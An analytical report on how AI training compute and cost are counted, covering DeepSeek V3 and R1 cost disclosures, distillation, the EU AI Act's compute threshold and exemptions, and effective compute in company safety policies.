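DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. Investors sold technology shares because they feared that DeepSeek's cheaper systems threatened companies such as Nvidia, according to CTV News. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, according to the newsletter article *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment*. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of the release, put V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models.

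V3 still looks efficient in a fairer comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, and describes Llama as no better than V3. Both figures mainly cover the training of the released model, and V3's is about an eleventh of Llama's. The parameter formula gives a similar ratio for operations, because V3 activates less than a tenth as many parameters for each token. The saving therefore came mostly from the model's design rather than from running the chips faster. At $2 an hour, Llama's chip-hours would have cost about $62 million.

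V3's reported cost is harder to compare with OpenAI's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. He gave no breakdown, so it isn't clear whether his figure includes experiments. If it does, comparing it with V3's $5.6 million, which excludes them, makes V3 look cheaper than it was.

Critics thought that V3 had cost far more than DeepSeek reported. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that estimates range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. At $2 an hour, $300 million would buy 150 million chip-hours, enough to run DeepSeek's 2,048 chips for more than eight years. Estimates that high must assume many more chips or include other costs, such as buying hardware. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that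 the problem was the ban on exports of advanced chips. The low cost of the final run is therefore poor evidence that the company had a small budget.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own models, still lists V3's cost as $5.576 million. A government that budgeted that amount could perhaps pay for a final training run, but it would have nothing left for the research needed to make the run succeed.

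### What DeepSeek disclosed later

The first version of DeepSeek's paper on R1, from January 2025, gave no training cost. The company published one that September, in the supplement to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which appeared in the journal *Nature*. The updated version of the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the same breakdown:

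| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

These figures cover only the last steps of building R1. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the model that V3's main training had produced, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for that base model. The table also omits the hours of preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on another type of chip, the A100. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* nevertheless compared the $294,000 with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that building a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion.

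DeepSeek also counted different work in the two models' totals. R1's total includes creating training examples and training a precursor model, while V3's table doesn't list either separately. Both totals can be correct, but readers need to know about this difference to compare them.

The abstract and introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) omit chip-hours and dollar costs, both of which appeared in the introduction to V3's report. They do give the inputs to the parameter formula. The larger model, V4-Pro, activates 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 3 percent below the EU's legal threshold, but it excludes the operations that relate tokens to one another and any later training. Including them could push the total over the threshold.

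### Whether to count the teacher

In the last stage of V3's training, DeepSeek used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An internal R1 model generated examples of reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and code. DeepSeek also trained expert models for particular subjects and used them to produce examples for V3. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, drafted answers for tasks such as creative writing.

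V3's table lists 5,000 chip-hours for this whole stage, which is less than three hours on the 2,048-chip cluster. That is far too little to include training a model like R1, which took 41,000 chip-hours, not counting the training of its forerunner.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that the total should include the teacher model, along with all other computing that the developer pays for in the project, such as data preparation and versions that it trained and then discarded. Their main concern is that if a rule counts only the student's training, a developer can put most of its compute into a teacher, transfer the teacher's capabilities to a student with little further compute, and report a small total for a very capable model. They give V3 as an example and call DeepSeek's reporting "myopic".

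When DeepSeek added examples generated by R1 to the training of V2.5, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2 percent.

Casper and colleagues concluded in February 2025, before DeepSeek had published R1's cost, that V3 had cost much more than $6 million. The later figures suggest that the teacher was not the main reason. Adding all 147,000 of R1's GPU hours would raise V3's total by only 5 percent, to about $5.9 million. This estimate is rough because the teacher was an internal model that may have differed from the released R1. If DeepSeek built it on an older base model, that model's training would add more. But if V3 did cost several times the reported amount, the excluded research is a more likely explanation than the teacher's final training.

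There are also good reasons to leave out the teacher's training cost. DeepSeek released R1 as a separate product, so one could argue that V3's total should include only the cost of generating the examples. Including the teacher's full cost can also count the same work twice, because R1 started from V3-Base and reused some of V3's training examples, while V3 learned from an R1 model. If each model's total included the full cost of the other, adding the two totals would overstate what DeepSeek spent.

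*Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for carbon emissions. If every organisation that used Llama 3 reported all the emissions from training it, the same emissions would be counted thousands of times, and if none did, they would not be counted at all. Only the original developer could report them, or the developer could assign a share to each download, but neither method has become standard.

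It is also hard to decide how far back to trace the models that a model learned from. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it didn't add such material deliberately. Hardly anyone would include the cost of training those models in V3's. Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that other organisations have made freely available. They suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer itself had released shortly beforehand, since otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then leave it out of the count.

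Under their rule, a developer that trains its own teacher model must count the teacher's training, but a rival that pays to query an identical teacher counts only the queries. That makes sense for measuring what each company spent. It works less well when compute is used to estimate what a model can do, because both student models may have learned the same things.

The case for leaving out teacher models is weaker for V4. DeepSeek trained separate experts in mathematics, coding and other areas, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Training these experts was a step in making V4, so it belongs in V4's total even if R1's training doesn't belong in V3's.

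### How much a final-run figure can omit

Bashir and colleagues, who work at Amazon, collected figures for three models whose developers had reported emissions for the whole project. The final training run accounted for about half of those emissions for OLMo and 37 percent for BLOOM, both language models, but only 4 percent for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. Bashir and colleagues conclude that a project takes two to three times the computing of its final run when the design is well understood, and up to 25 times when it is new.

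Denain and Wu instead compared the estimated cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development. The last column below shows what V3 would have cost in total if the reported $5.576 million were the same share of that cost.

| Model or company | Final runs' share | Total ÷ final runs | Implied cost of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | About 50% | 2 | $11 million |
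| BLOOM | 37% | 2.7 | $15 million |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4.4 | $25 million |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 8.1 | $45 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 10.4 | $58 million |
| Moshi | 4% | 25 | $139 million |

A cost in the tens of millions of dollars therefore seems quite possible, while several hundred million is hard to reach with computing alone. V3 is hard to place within the range. DeepSeek had already tested the main parts of the design in V2, which suggests a low ratio, but it was also the first to show that 8-bit training worked at this scale, which suggests a higher one. A ratio of 25 would mean about 70 million chip-hours, which would take the 2,048-chip cluster nearly four years.

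The estimated shares of compute spending that went to companies' final training runs are also imprecise. The OpenAI estimate relies on press reports of investor documents that listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024, for a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8 percent. The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's low assumptions about chips, days and price together imply about $130 million, and its high ones about $1.2 billion.

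MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Their spending totals are therefore firmer, although Z.ai's covers only computing it bought from others. The costs of their final training runs are still estimates. A single model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated final-run costs. Without the Hailuo family, the estimated share of MiniMax's research spending that went to final runs drops from 22.6 to 12.2 percent.

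A company's research budget also pays for future models and ones it abandons, so these ratios probably overstate the research spending behind one model. They compare amounts of money, and Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the ratio for operations is likely to be lower.

More recent figures show larger budgets but not how companies divide them. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, but that sum includes the cost of running its products. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is preparing for a possible stock market listing, which may require it to disclose more.

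### Shared research and logged jobs

Deciding whether V3 would have existed without a particular experiment left out of its reported cost requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, as setting a forest baseline does. V3 reused parts of V2's design. Without V2, DeepSeek might have built V3 later, at greater cost or not at all, and nobody can check which. If developers could include only the experiments that a model depended on, they would have as much freedom as forest projects had in choosing their baselines.

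DeepSeek's test with V2.5 measured how much R1's examples improved a score. But no experiment can determine what fraction of R1's 147,000 chip-hours should count toward V3's training, because that depends on an accounting rule.

An auditor can avoid the counterfactual by asking which jobs ran for the V3 project. The cluster's software can record how many chips each job used and for how long. Engineers may mislabel some jobs, and some research serves several models, so the developer still needs a rule for dividing that research's compute among them. But the logs limit how much that rule can change the total.

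Suppose a developer logs 3 million chip-hours for a model's final run, 4 million for experiments specific to that model, and 6 million for research that also helped two other models.

| Rule for the shared research | Model's total, million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 7 |
| Divide it equally among the three models | 9 |
| Charge all of it to this model | 13 |

The strictest rule gives less than twice the total of the most lenient one, and a reader with all three inputs can apply any of the rules. By contrast, a forest baseline would still be a guess even if the developer disclosed every input.

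Leaving out the experiments altogether has a much larger effect. It reduces the total to 3 million, and a developer could report that figure without falsifying any logs.

### What itemised reports would settle

Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit an itemised report that auditors can check, with a reason for every estimate and exemption. For V3, this report would list the final run, discarded experiments, the expert models, the R1 teacher and the generation of examples separately. Readers could then see whether the 5,000 hours of further training included the expert models. They could also compare V3's final run with Llama's and, separately, V3's development compute with other companies' research budgets.

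Much of the data should already exist. Bashir and colleagues point out that companies could calculate the ratio of total to final-run hours by adding up the experiments in their tracking software. *DeepLoop* (2026), a research paper on language model design, does this on a small scale. It reports about 3,700 chip-hours for the main experiments it presents and about 7,000 for exploratory ones it left out, so the main experiments took about 35 percent of the total.

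Itemising wouldn't settle how to divide shared research, and a developer could still omit an entry. Auditors would be more likely to notice an omission if the report covered the whole cluster as well as the model. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips provide about 18 million chip-hours a year, and V3's reported training used less than a sixth of that. The company would have to account for the other 15 million, whether it used them for experiments or other models or left the chips idle.

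## What counts toward the EU's training compute threshold

DeepSeek could choose which work to include in V3's published cost. Developers have less choice when working out whether a model crosses the EU's legal threshold, because the European Commission has issued rules on what to count. Those rules leave out a lot of computing, however, and other rulebooks differ widely on what to include.

### The presumption of systemic risk

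The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could seriously affect public health, security or society as a whole. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to belong in this group if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

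The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well before a large run begins, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for them to estimate the total training compute before the run starts.

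A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof and can't rely on safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The compute total therefore determines which developers have to notify the Commission, but it doesn't permanently settle a model's legal status.

Article 51 doesn't specify what "cumulative" covers. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, includes all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that AI models produce). Cluster logs don't show the purpose of each job, so someone has to decide which jobs qualify.

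### What the Commission includes and exempts

The European Commission tells developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly updates its parameters. It then lists exemptions.

| Work | Counted? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Yes | Updates the parameters |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes | The developer needed the rejects to find the samples it kept |
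| Training earlier models whose parameters went into this one | Yes | None given |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | May look the same as other public data |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | Helps only through lessons people learned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | None given |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No | None given |
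| Testing the model | No | Doesn't improve it |
| Recomputation to save memory | No | None given |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100. If it distills a model by training it on private examples from a teacher model, it counts the operations used to write the examples but not those used to train the teacher. So DeepSeek would count the computing R1 used to write examples for V3, but not the 147,000 chip-hours used to train R1.

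Exempting the teacher fits poorly with the general rule, since a teacher's training contributes to what the student can do. The exemption might be justified as a way to avoid double counting when V3 and R1 each include the other's compute. The exemption for failed experiments is easier to defend. If one company finds a good design on its first attempt and another finds it on its tenth, their final models will be equally capable.

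Later training by the same developer adds to the model's original compute total. The Commission treats all the developer's work on a model from the start of its large pre-training run, including work done after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by releasing a model early and presenting each later round of training as a new model.

An estimate is acceptable if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. Read literally, this would let a developer report 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations when the true total was 10.5 × 10²⁴, since 8.1 plus 30 percent is just over 10.5. The Commission intended the margin for real difficulties, such as estimating a total before training has finished, and it expects developers to document their assumptions. American sulphur dioxide regulators required most monitors to be accurate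 to within 10 percent and adjusted later readings from monitors found to read low, a correction that the Commission's guidelines do not include.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they aren't binding on developers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When another company modifies the model

Many companies adapt models that somebody else trained. The European Commission normally treats such a company as the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

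Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the compute limit for a modification is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, more than the EU threshold. If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of the threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. For a model as large as Llama, that is about a quarter of the usual limit, so not knowing the original figure makes the rule stricter, as missing data did for sulphur monitors.

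The Commission uses a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more operations. A fixed limit would include minor changes to large models and exclude major changes to small ones.

The one-third rule can leave a gap, though. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The first company is below the threshold. The second has added less than a third of the original compute, so it doesn't normally become a provider. The resulting model took 10.5 × 10²⁴ operations in total, which is above the threshold, yet it seems that neither company would have to notify the Commission. The rule is only indicative, and the Commission could still designate the model, but it would first have to find out about the model.

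### Amendments and enforcement

The threshold appears to have survived the first revision of the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to an online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the revision delayed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, but did not roll back any rules already in force. The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

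The Act also allows the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology changes. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ because they think the present figure covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic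 risk.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of these powers concerns safety incidents at AI companies rather than compute totals. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to check claims about compute.

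There is also no official technical standard for counting training compute. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### One project under five rules

Suppose a developer has logged the exact compute used by every job in a project. All figures are in units of 10²⁴ operations, so the EU threshold is 10.

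| Work | Compute |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 6 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 3 |
| Training the teacher that wrote the data | 8 |
| Discarded experiments | 12 |
| Total | 30.5 |

The computation that updated the final model's parameters totals 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25. Adding the compute used to generate the synthetic data raises the total to 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so under the Commission's rules the developer must notify it. Counting all compute gives 30.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

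Erben and colleagues would count all compute that directly updates the released model's parameters. They would also count work that depends on the model's current state. For example, a model that learns by playing games against itself needs new games as it improves, so generating them is part of its training. They would leave out discarded branches and synthetic data that other models could reuse. In the invented project, the teacher generated the data separately and another model could learn from it too, so the compute used to generate it is excluded and the total is 7.5.

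The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group formed by large AI companies, recommends leaving out discarded versions and recomputation. The Forum argues that the final model contains no explicit information from discarded versions and that recomputation only saves memory. The brief doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer following it could report either 7.5 or 10.5. The Forum is stricter than the Commission about approximation, accepting shortcuts only if they change the total by less than 5 percent. But when several variants of one model cross a threshold, it recommends that the developer report only the best one every six months.

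The whole-project rule from Casper and colleagues gives 30.5, although 12 of those units went into versions that nobody will use.

California's law, SB 53, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data, so the clearest reading gives 7.5.

| Rule | Total | Above the EU threshold of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 7.5 | No |
| Erben and colleagues | 7.5 | No |
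| Frontier Model Forum | 7.5 or 10.5 | Depends on synthetic data |
| European Commission | 10.5 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | 30.5 | Yes |

The highest total is about four times the lowest, even though every entry in the developer's logs is exact. The gap could be larger for real projects, since some use far more computing for research than this one. But it matters only if a threshold lies between the totals. California's threshold would be 100 in these units, so this model would fall well below it under all five rules.

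The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025, before the state amended it to align with California's act, treated teacher models differently. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million. A regulator applying this rule doesn't have to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student's, because a student above the $5 million cost is covered whenever its teacher is. The rule would not cover the invented project, because its teacher is too small.

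These totals are only indirect measures of capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that even a simple sum of pre-training and later training may become a worse guide to capability, because an operation in later training can add more capability than one in pre-training. The invented developer could shift some compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning and get a stronger model with the same total.

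### Moving work into exempt categories

A developer that knows which work is exempt can plan the project around the exemptions. Each change in the next table lowers the total counted under the Commission's rules, but the project still uses 30.5 units of compute.

| Change | Counted total |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 10.5 |
| Make all the synthetic data public | 7.5 |
| Classify a fifth of the data generation as a failed experiment | 9.9 |
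| Move 2 units from the model's pre-training to the teacher's training | 8.5 |

Publishing the data would help competitors, who could also train on it, and would let outsiders inspect it. But the developer would no longer have to notify the Commission, even though the model would have learned exactly the same things from the data.

Reclassifying a batch takes less effort and is harder to detect. The Commission counts rejected samples but exempts failed data experiments whose results the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples in one job and keeps 10, all 100 count. If it runs ten jobs of 10 samples and keeps only one job's output, it might describe the other nine as failed experiments and count only 10 samples. An inspector would have to establish whether those nine jobs tested methods that didn't work, or whether all ten jobs used the same working method and the developer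 kept the best output.

Moving compute to the teacher changes how the developer builds the model, and might make it better or worse. Developers also use distillation for ordinary commercial reasons, since a small student is cheaper to run than a large teacher. A regulator therefore can't infer from a high ratio of teacher to student compute that the developer was trying to avoid the threshold.

This strategy has limits. A developer that released a teacher model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would have to comply for that model. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product. It could argue that training a commercial model is such a process, although the guidelines don't discuss that case.

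Erben and colleagues expect such problems to recur. They warn that each definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to find designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. Counting all compute would remove the incentive to move work between categories but would also discourage useful experiments.

### Whether developers can track synthetic data

Developers can object that the compute used to generate synthetic data is hard to count. A pre-training run is one large job with its own logs, but synthetic data may come from thousands of smaller jobs that different teams ran over several years. Engineers filter the results, mix them with human writing and reuse them in later models. A developer that bought the data may not know which model generated it or how many samples the seller threw away.

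The objection has some merit. The Commission accepts part of it by exempting public synthetic data, and the proposal from Erben and colleagues to exclude reusable data would avoid most of the record-keeping. The guidelines also don't specify how to count private synthetic data that a developer uses for several models. Read literally, they would add all the compute used to generate that data to each model's total.

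But a developer doesn't need a log of every job to make a reasonable estimate. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so the 6 in the parameter formula becomes a 2:

compute for synthetic data ≈ 2 × teacher's parameters × tokens generated

If the teacher in the invented project has 100 billion parameters, it could generate about 15 trillion tokens with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A developer that trained on all of that text would be unlikely to lose track of it. If the developer kept only a tenth, the other 13.5 trillion tokens might leave few traces, so rejected samples are what developers most need to record as they go. Smaller amounts are easier to lose track of but seldom affect whether a model crosses the threshold.

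### A fixed boundary and a chosen baseline

The Commission's rule is the same for everyone, so an AI developer subject to the Act can't choose between totals of 7.5 and 30.5 the way forest developers could choose among methodologies, reference areas and models. If the invented developer left out its private synthetic data, an auditor with the logs could show that the correct total was 10.5. If the Commission later decided to count teachers, anyone with the itemised list could add 8. People choose both boundaries and baselines, but the two differ in kind because no records could settle a forest baseline in this way.

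The European Commission has already publicly changed the amount of training compute it treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A draft of its guidelines proposed 10²² operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final version uses 10²³, because the Commission decided that several small research models among its examples weren't representative. The change applied equally to all developers, who couldn't choose which of their models it covered.

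An AI developer can still design a project around the exemptions in a fixed rule, much as power plants volunteered for sulphur trading when the fixed formula favoured them. But the sulphur formula estimated emissions that nobody could observe, whereas the compute total is defined by the rule itself. A developer that moves 2 units of compute to its teacher and reports 8.5 has therefore reported correctly, although 8.5 is now a poorer guide to what the model can do.

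Some of the Commission's categories require judgements about cause. To decide whether an experiment helped only by teaching people something, an inspector may have to ask what the model would have been like without it. In the invented project, however, a dispute over which data experiments failed can change the total by at most the 3 units the developer logged for generating data.

When developers publish compute figures voluntarily, no rule specifies what they must include. They can choose which compute to count after seeing the results, as developers of forest offset projects could choose a methodology.

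The guidelines don't require even developers subject to the Act to itemise their total. A notification must give the total and explain how it was estimated, but a developer that calculates a total below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission. If the invented developer classified one batch of data as a failed experiment and arrived at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, the Commission wouldn't see that decision unless it asked for the developer's files. Requiring an itemised list from any developer whose whole project exceeded 10²⁵ operations would show the Commission such decisions, without imposing the systemic-risk duties on every model covered by a list.

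## Effective compute and the crediting of better algorithms

The EU and Californian thresholds ignore how good a developer's algorithms are, so two models with equal totals can differ widely in what they can do. Effective compute is an attempt to correct for this:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier is the compute a reference algorithm would have needed for the same result, divided by the compute the developer used. "Algorithm" here covers both the model's design and its training method. If a run of 10²⁵ operations produces a model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ with an older method, the multiplier is 5. Utilisation, which describes how busy the chips are, is a separate kind of efficiency. Logs can show the physical compute, but nobody trained the same model with the older method, so the multiplier is a counterfactual estimate, like a forest baseline.

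### Triggers in company safety policies

AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and they need a rule for when to test again. A rule based on physical compute alone would miss a model that had improved through better training methods. Anthropic (2023) therefore used effective compute in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment on catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined the term as "roughly the amount of compute it would have taken to train a model" without any improvements in training techniques.

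Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. It aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model just short of triggering the warning could then grow fourfold before the next compute-based test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level, which is a thin margin for an estimated quantity. If effective compute had really grown sixfold when Anthropic calculated fourfold, the model would already be at the dangerous level, unless the three-monthly test had given a warning first.

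The sixfold buffer didn't last. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, still on its website, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. The company could not predict such buffers confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a lower trigger. It called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough", but it didn't explain how to calculate effective compute.

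The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger and defined effective compute more precisely. Under this definition, effective compute has grown by a factor of K if performance has improved as much as it would have from training the baseline model with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It described the method as an open research question and said the company might replace the metric. It had no equivalent measure for improvements in fine-tuning and prompting, so it counted those in calendar time.

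Both companies later stopped using a multiple as a trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release and other deployments that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) mentions the fourfold trigger only in its history of changes.

| Policy | When to test or report |
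|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× effective compute, or every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2× effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4× effective compute, or 6 months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before releasing any frontier model, and for other significant deployments |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every 3 to 6 months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model |

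OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule needs no multiplier because it applies however much the model has improved.

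Effective compute still appears as an illustration in Anthropic's 2026 policy. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which Anthropic would recognise partly by a doubling in the rate of progress. If a normal year brought three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the "effective scaleup" would be ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not cross this threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to act on a guess about how fast progress would have been without those tools, but it must still judge whether AI plausibly caused any doubling it observes.

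### Estimating the multiplier from past models

One way to estimate the multiplier is to collect results from past models and work out how much of their improvement extra compute can't explain. The standard estimate came from Ho and colleagues, whose *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 results from models released between 2012 and 2023. Each result includes the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The researchers fitted equations of roughly this form:

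loss = minimum + a ÷ (effective parameters)^α + b ÷ (effective tokens)^β

The minimum is the loss that no model can get below. Effective parameters and effective tokens are the actual counts multiplied by factors that grow at a constant rate each year. Fitting finds the constants and growth rates that best match the results. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, combining the two growth rates gives the growth in effective compute.

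"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, in its preferred model, that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval is wide, since it corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of anywhere from about 1.8 to 6.3 per year.

| Age of the reference algorithm | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
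|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.8 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Two years | 3.2 | 7.2 | 40 |

For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates a doubling time of about 9 months, with an even wider interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found that the compute needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 network, halved every 16 months. That figure is well inside the later interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but their estimates imply very different multipliers over several years.

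This method credits algorithms with any performance gain that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. If later developers also had cleaner data, or tuned their models more carefully for the test, the multiplier would include those gains too.

### Retraining without the improvement

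Researchers can also remove an innovation, train the model again and see how much more compute it needs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) did this with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other studies that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than 100-fold, whereas the estimate from Ho and colleagues implies about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

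Much of the gap depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, was common in the early 2010s before the transformer replaced it. The transformer's advantage grew as they added compute. By extrapolating that trend and adding estimates from the literature, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Small models had gained far less from a decade of better algorithms than the standard estimate suggested.

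Some invented numbers show how an advantage can grow like this. Suppose that the part of the loss above the minimum falls in proportion to compute^−0.05 with an old algorithm and compute^−0.06 with a new one, and that the two perform equally well at some small size. Then:

multiplier = (compute ÷ compute at that size)^0.2

No single number describes how much better the new algorithm is, because its multiplier grows with compute. At the small size the multiplier is 1, so the algorithm seems worthless. With 100 times the compute the multiplier is 2.5, and with a million times it is 16.

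In historical data, an efficiency multiplier that grows with compute is hard to distinguish from a steady flow of new ideas, because compute increased over time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and put the standard estimate of algorithmic progress at 2.83-fold a year. A multiplier that rose in proportion to compute^0.74 would produce the 2.83-fold figure even if nobody invented anything after the first year.

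*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that the simple formula, in which capability equals algorithmic quality times compute, is wrong. It offers an extreme alternative:

capability = min(algorithmic quality, compute) × compute

If algorithmic quality is 100, a run with 10 units of compute gets a multiplier of only 10, and a run needs at least 100 units to get a multiplier of 100. A better algorithm would not raise the smaller run's multiplier.

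But the same paper suggests that past gains may also have favoured large models because researchers expected to have more compute each year and so looked for algorithms that work at large scale. If so, a company that could no longer buy more chips might redirect its research and find improvements that help at its current scale. The historical record can't show how large those improvements would be, because compute for leading models kept growing throughout.

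### One run, several multipliers

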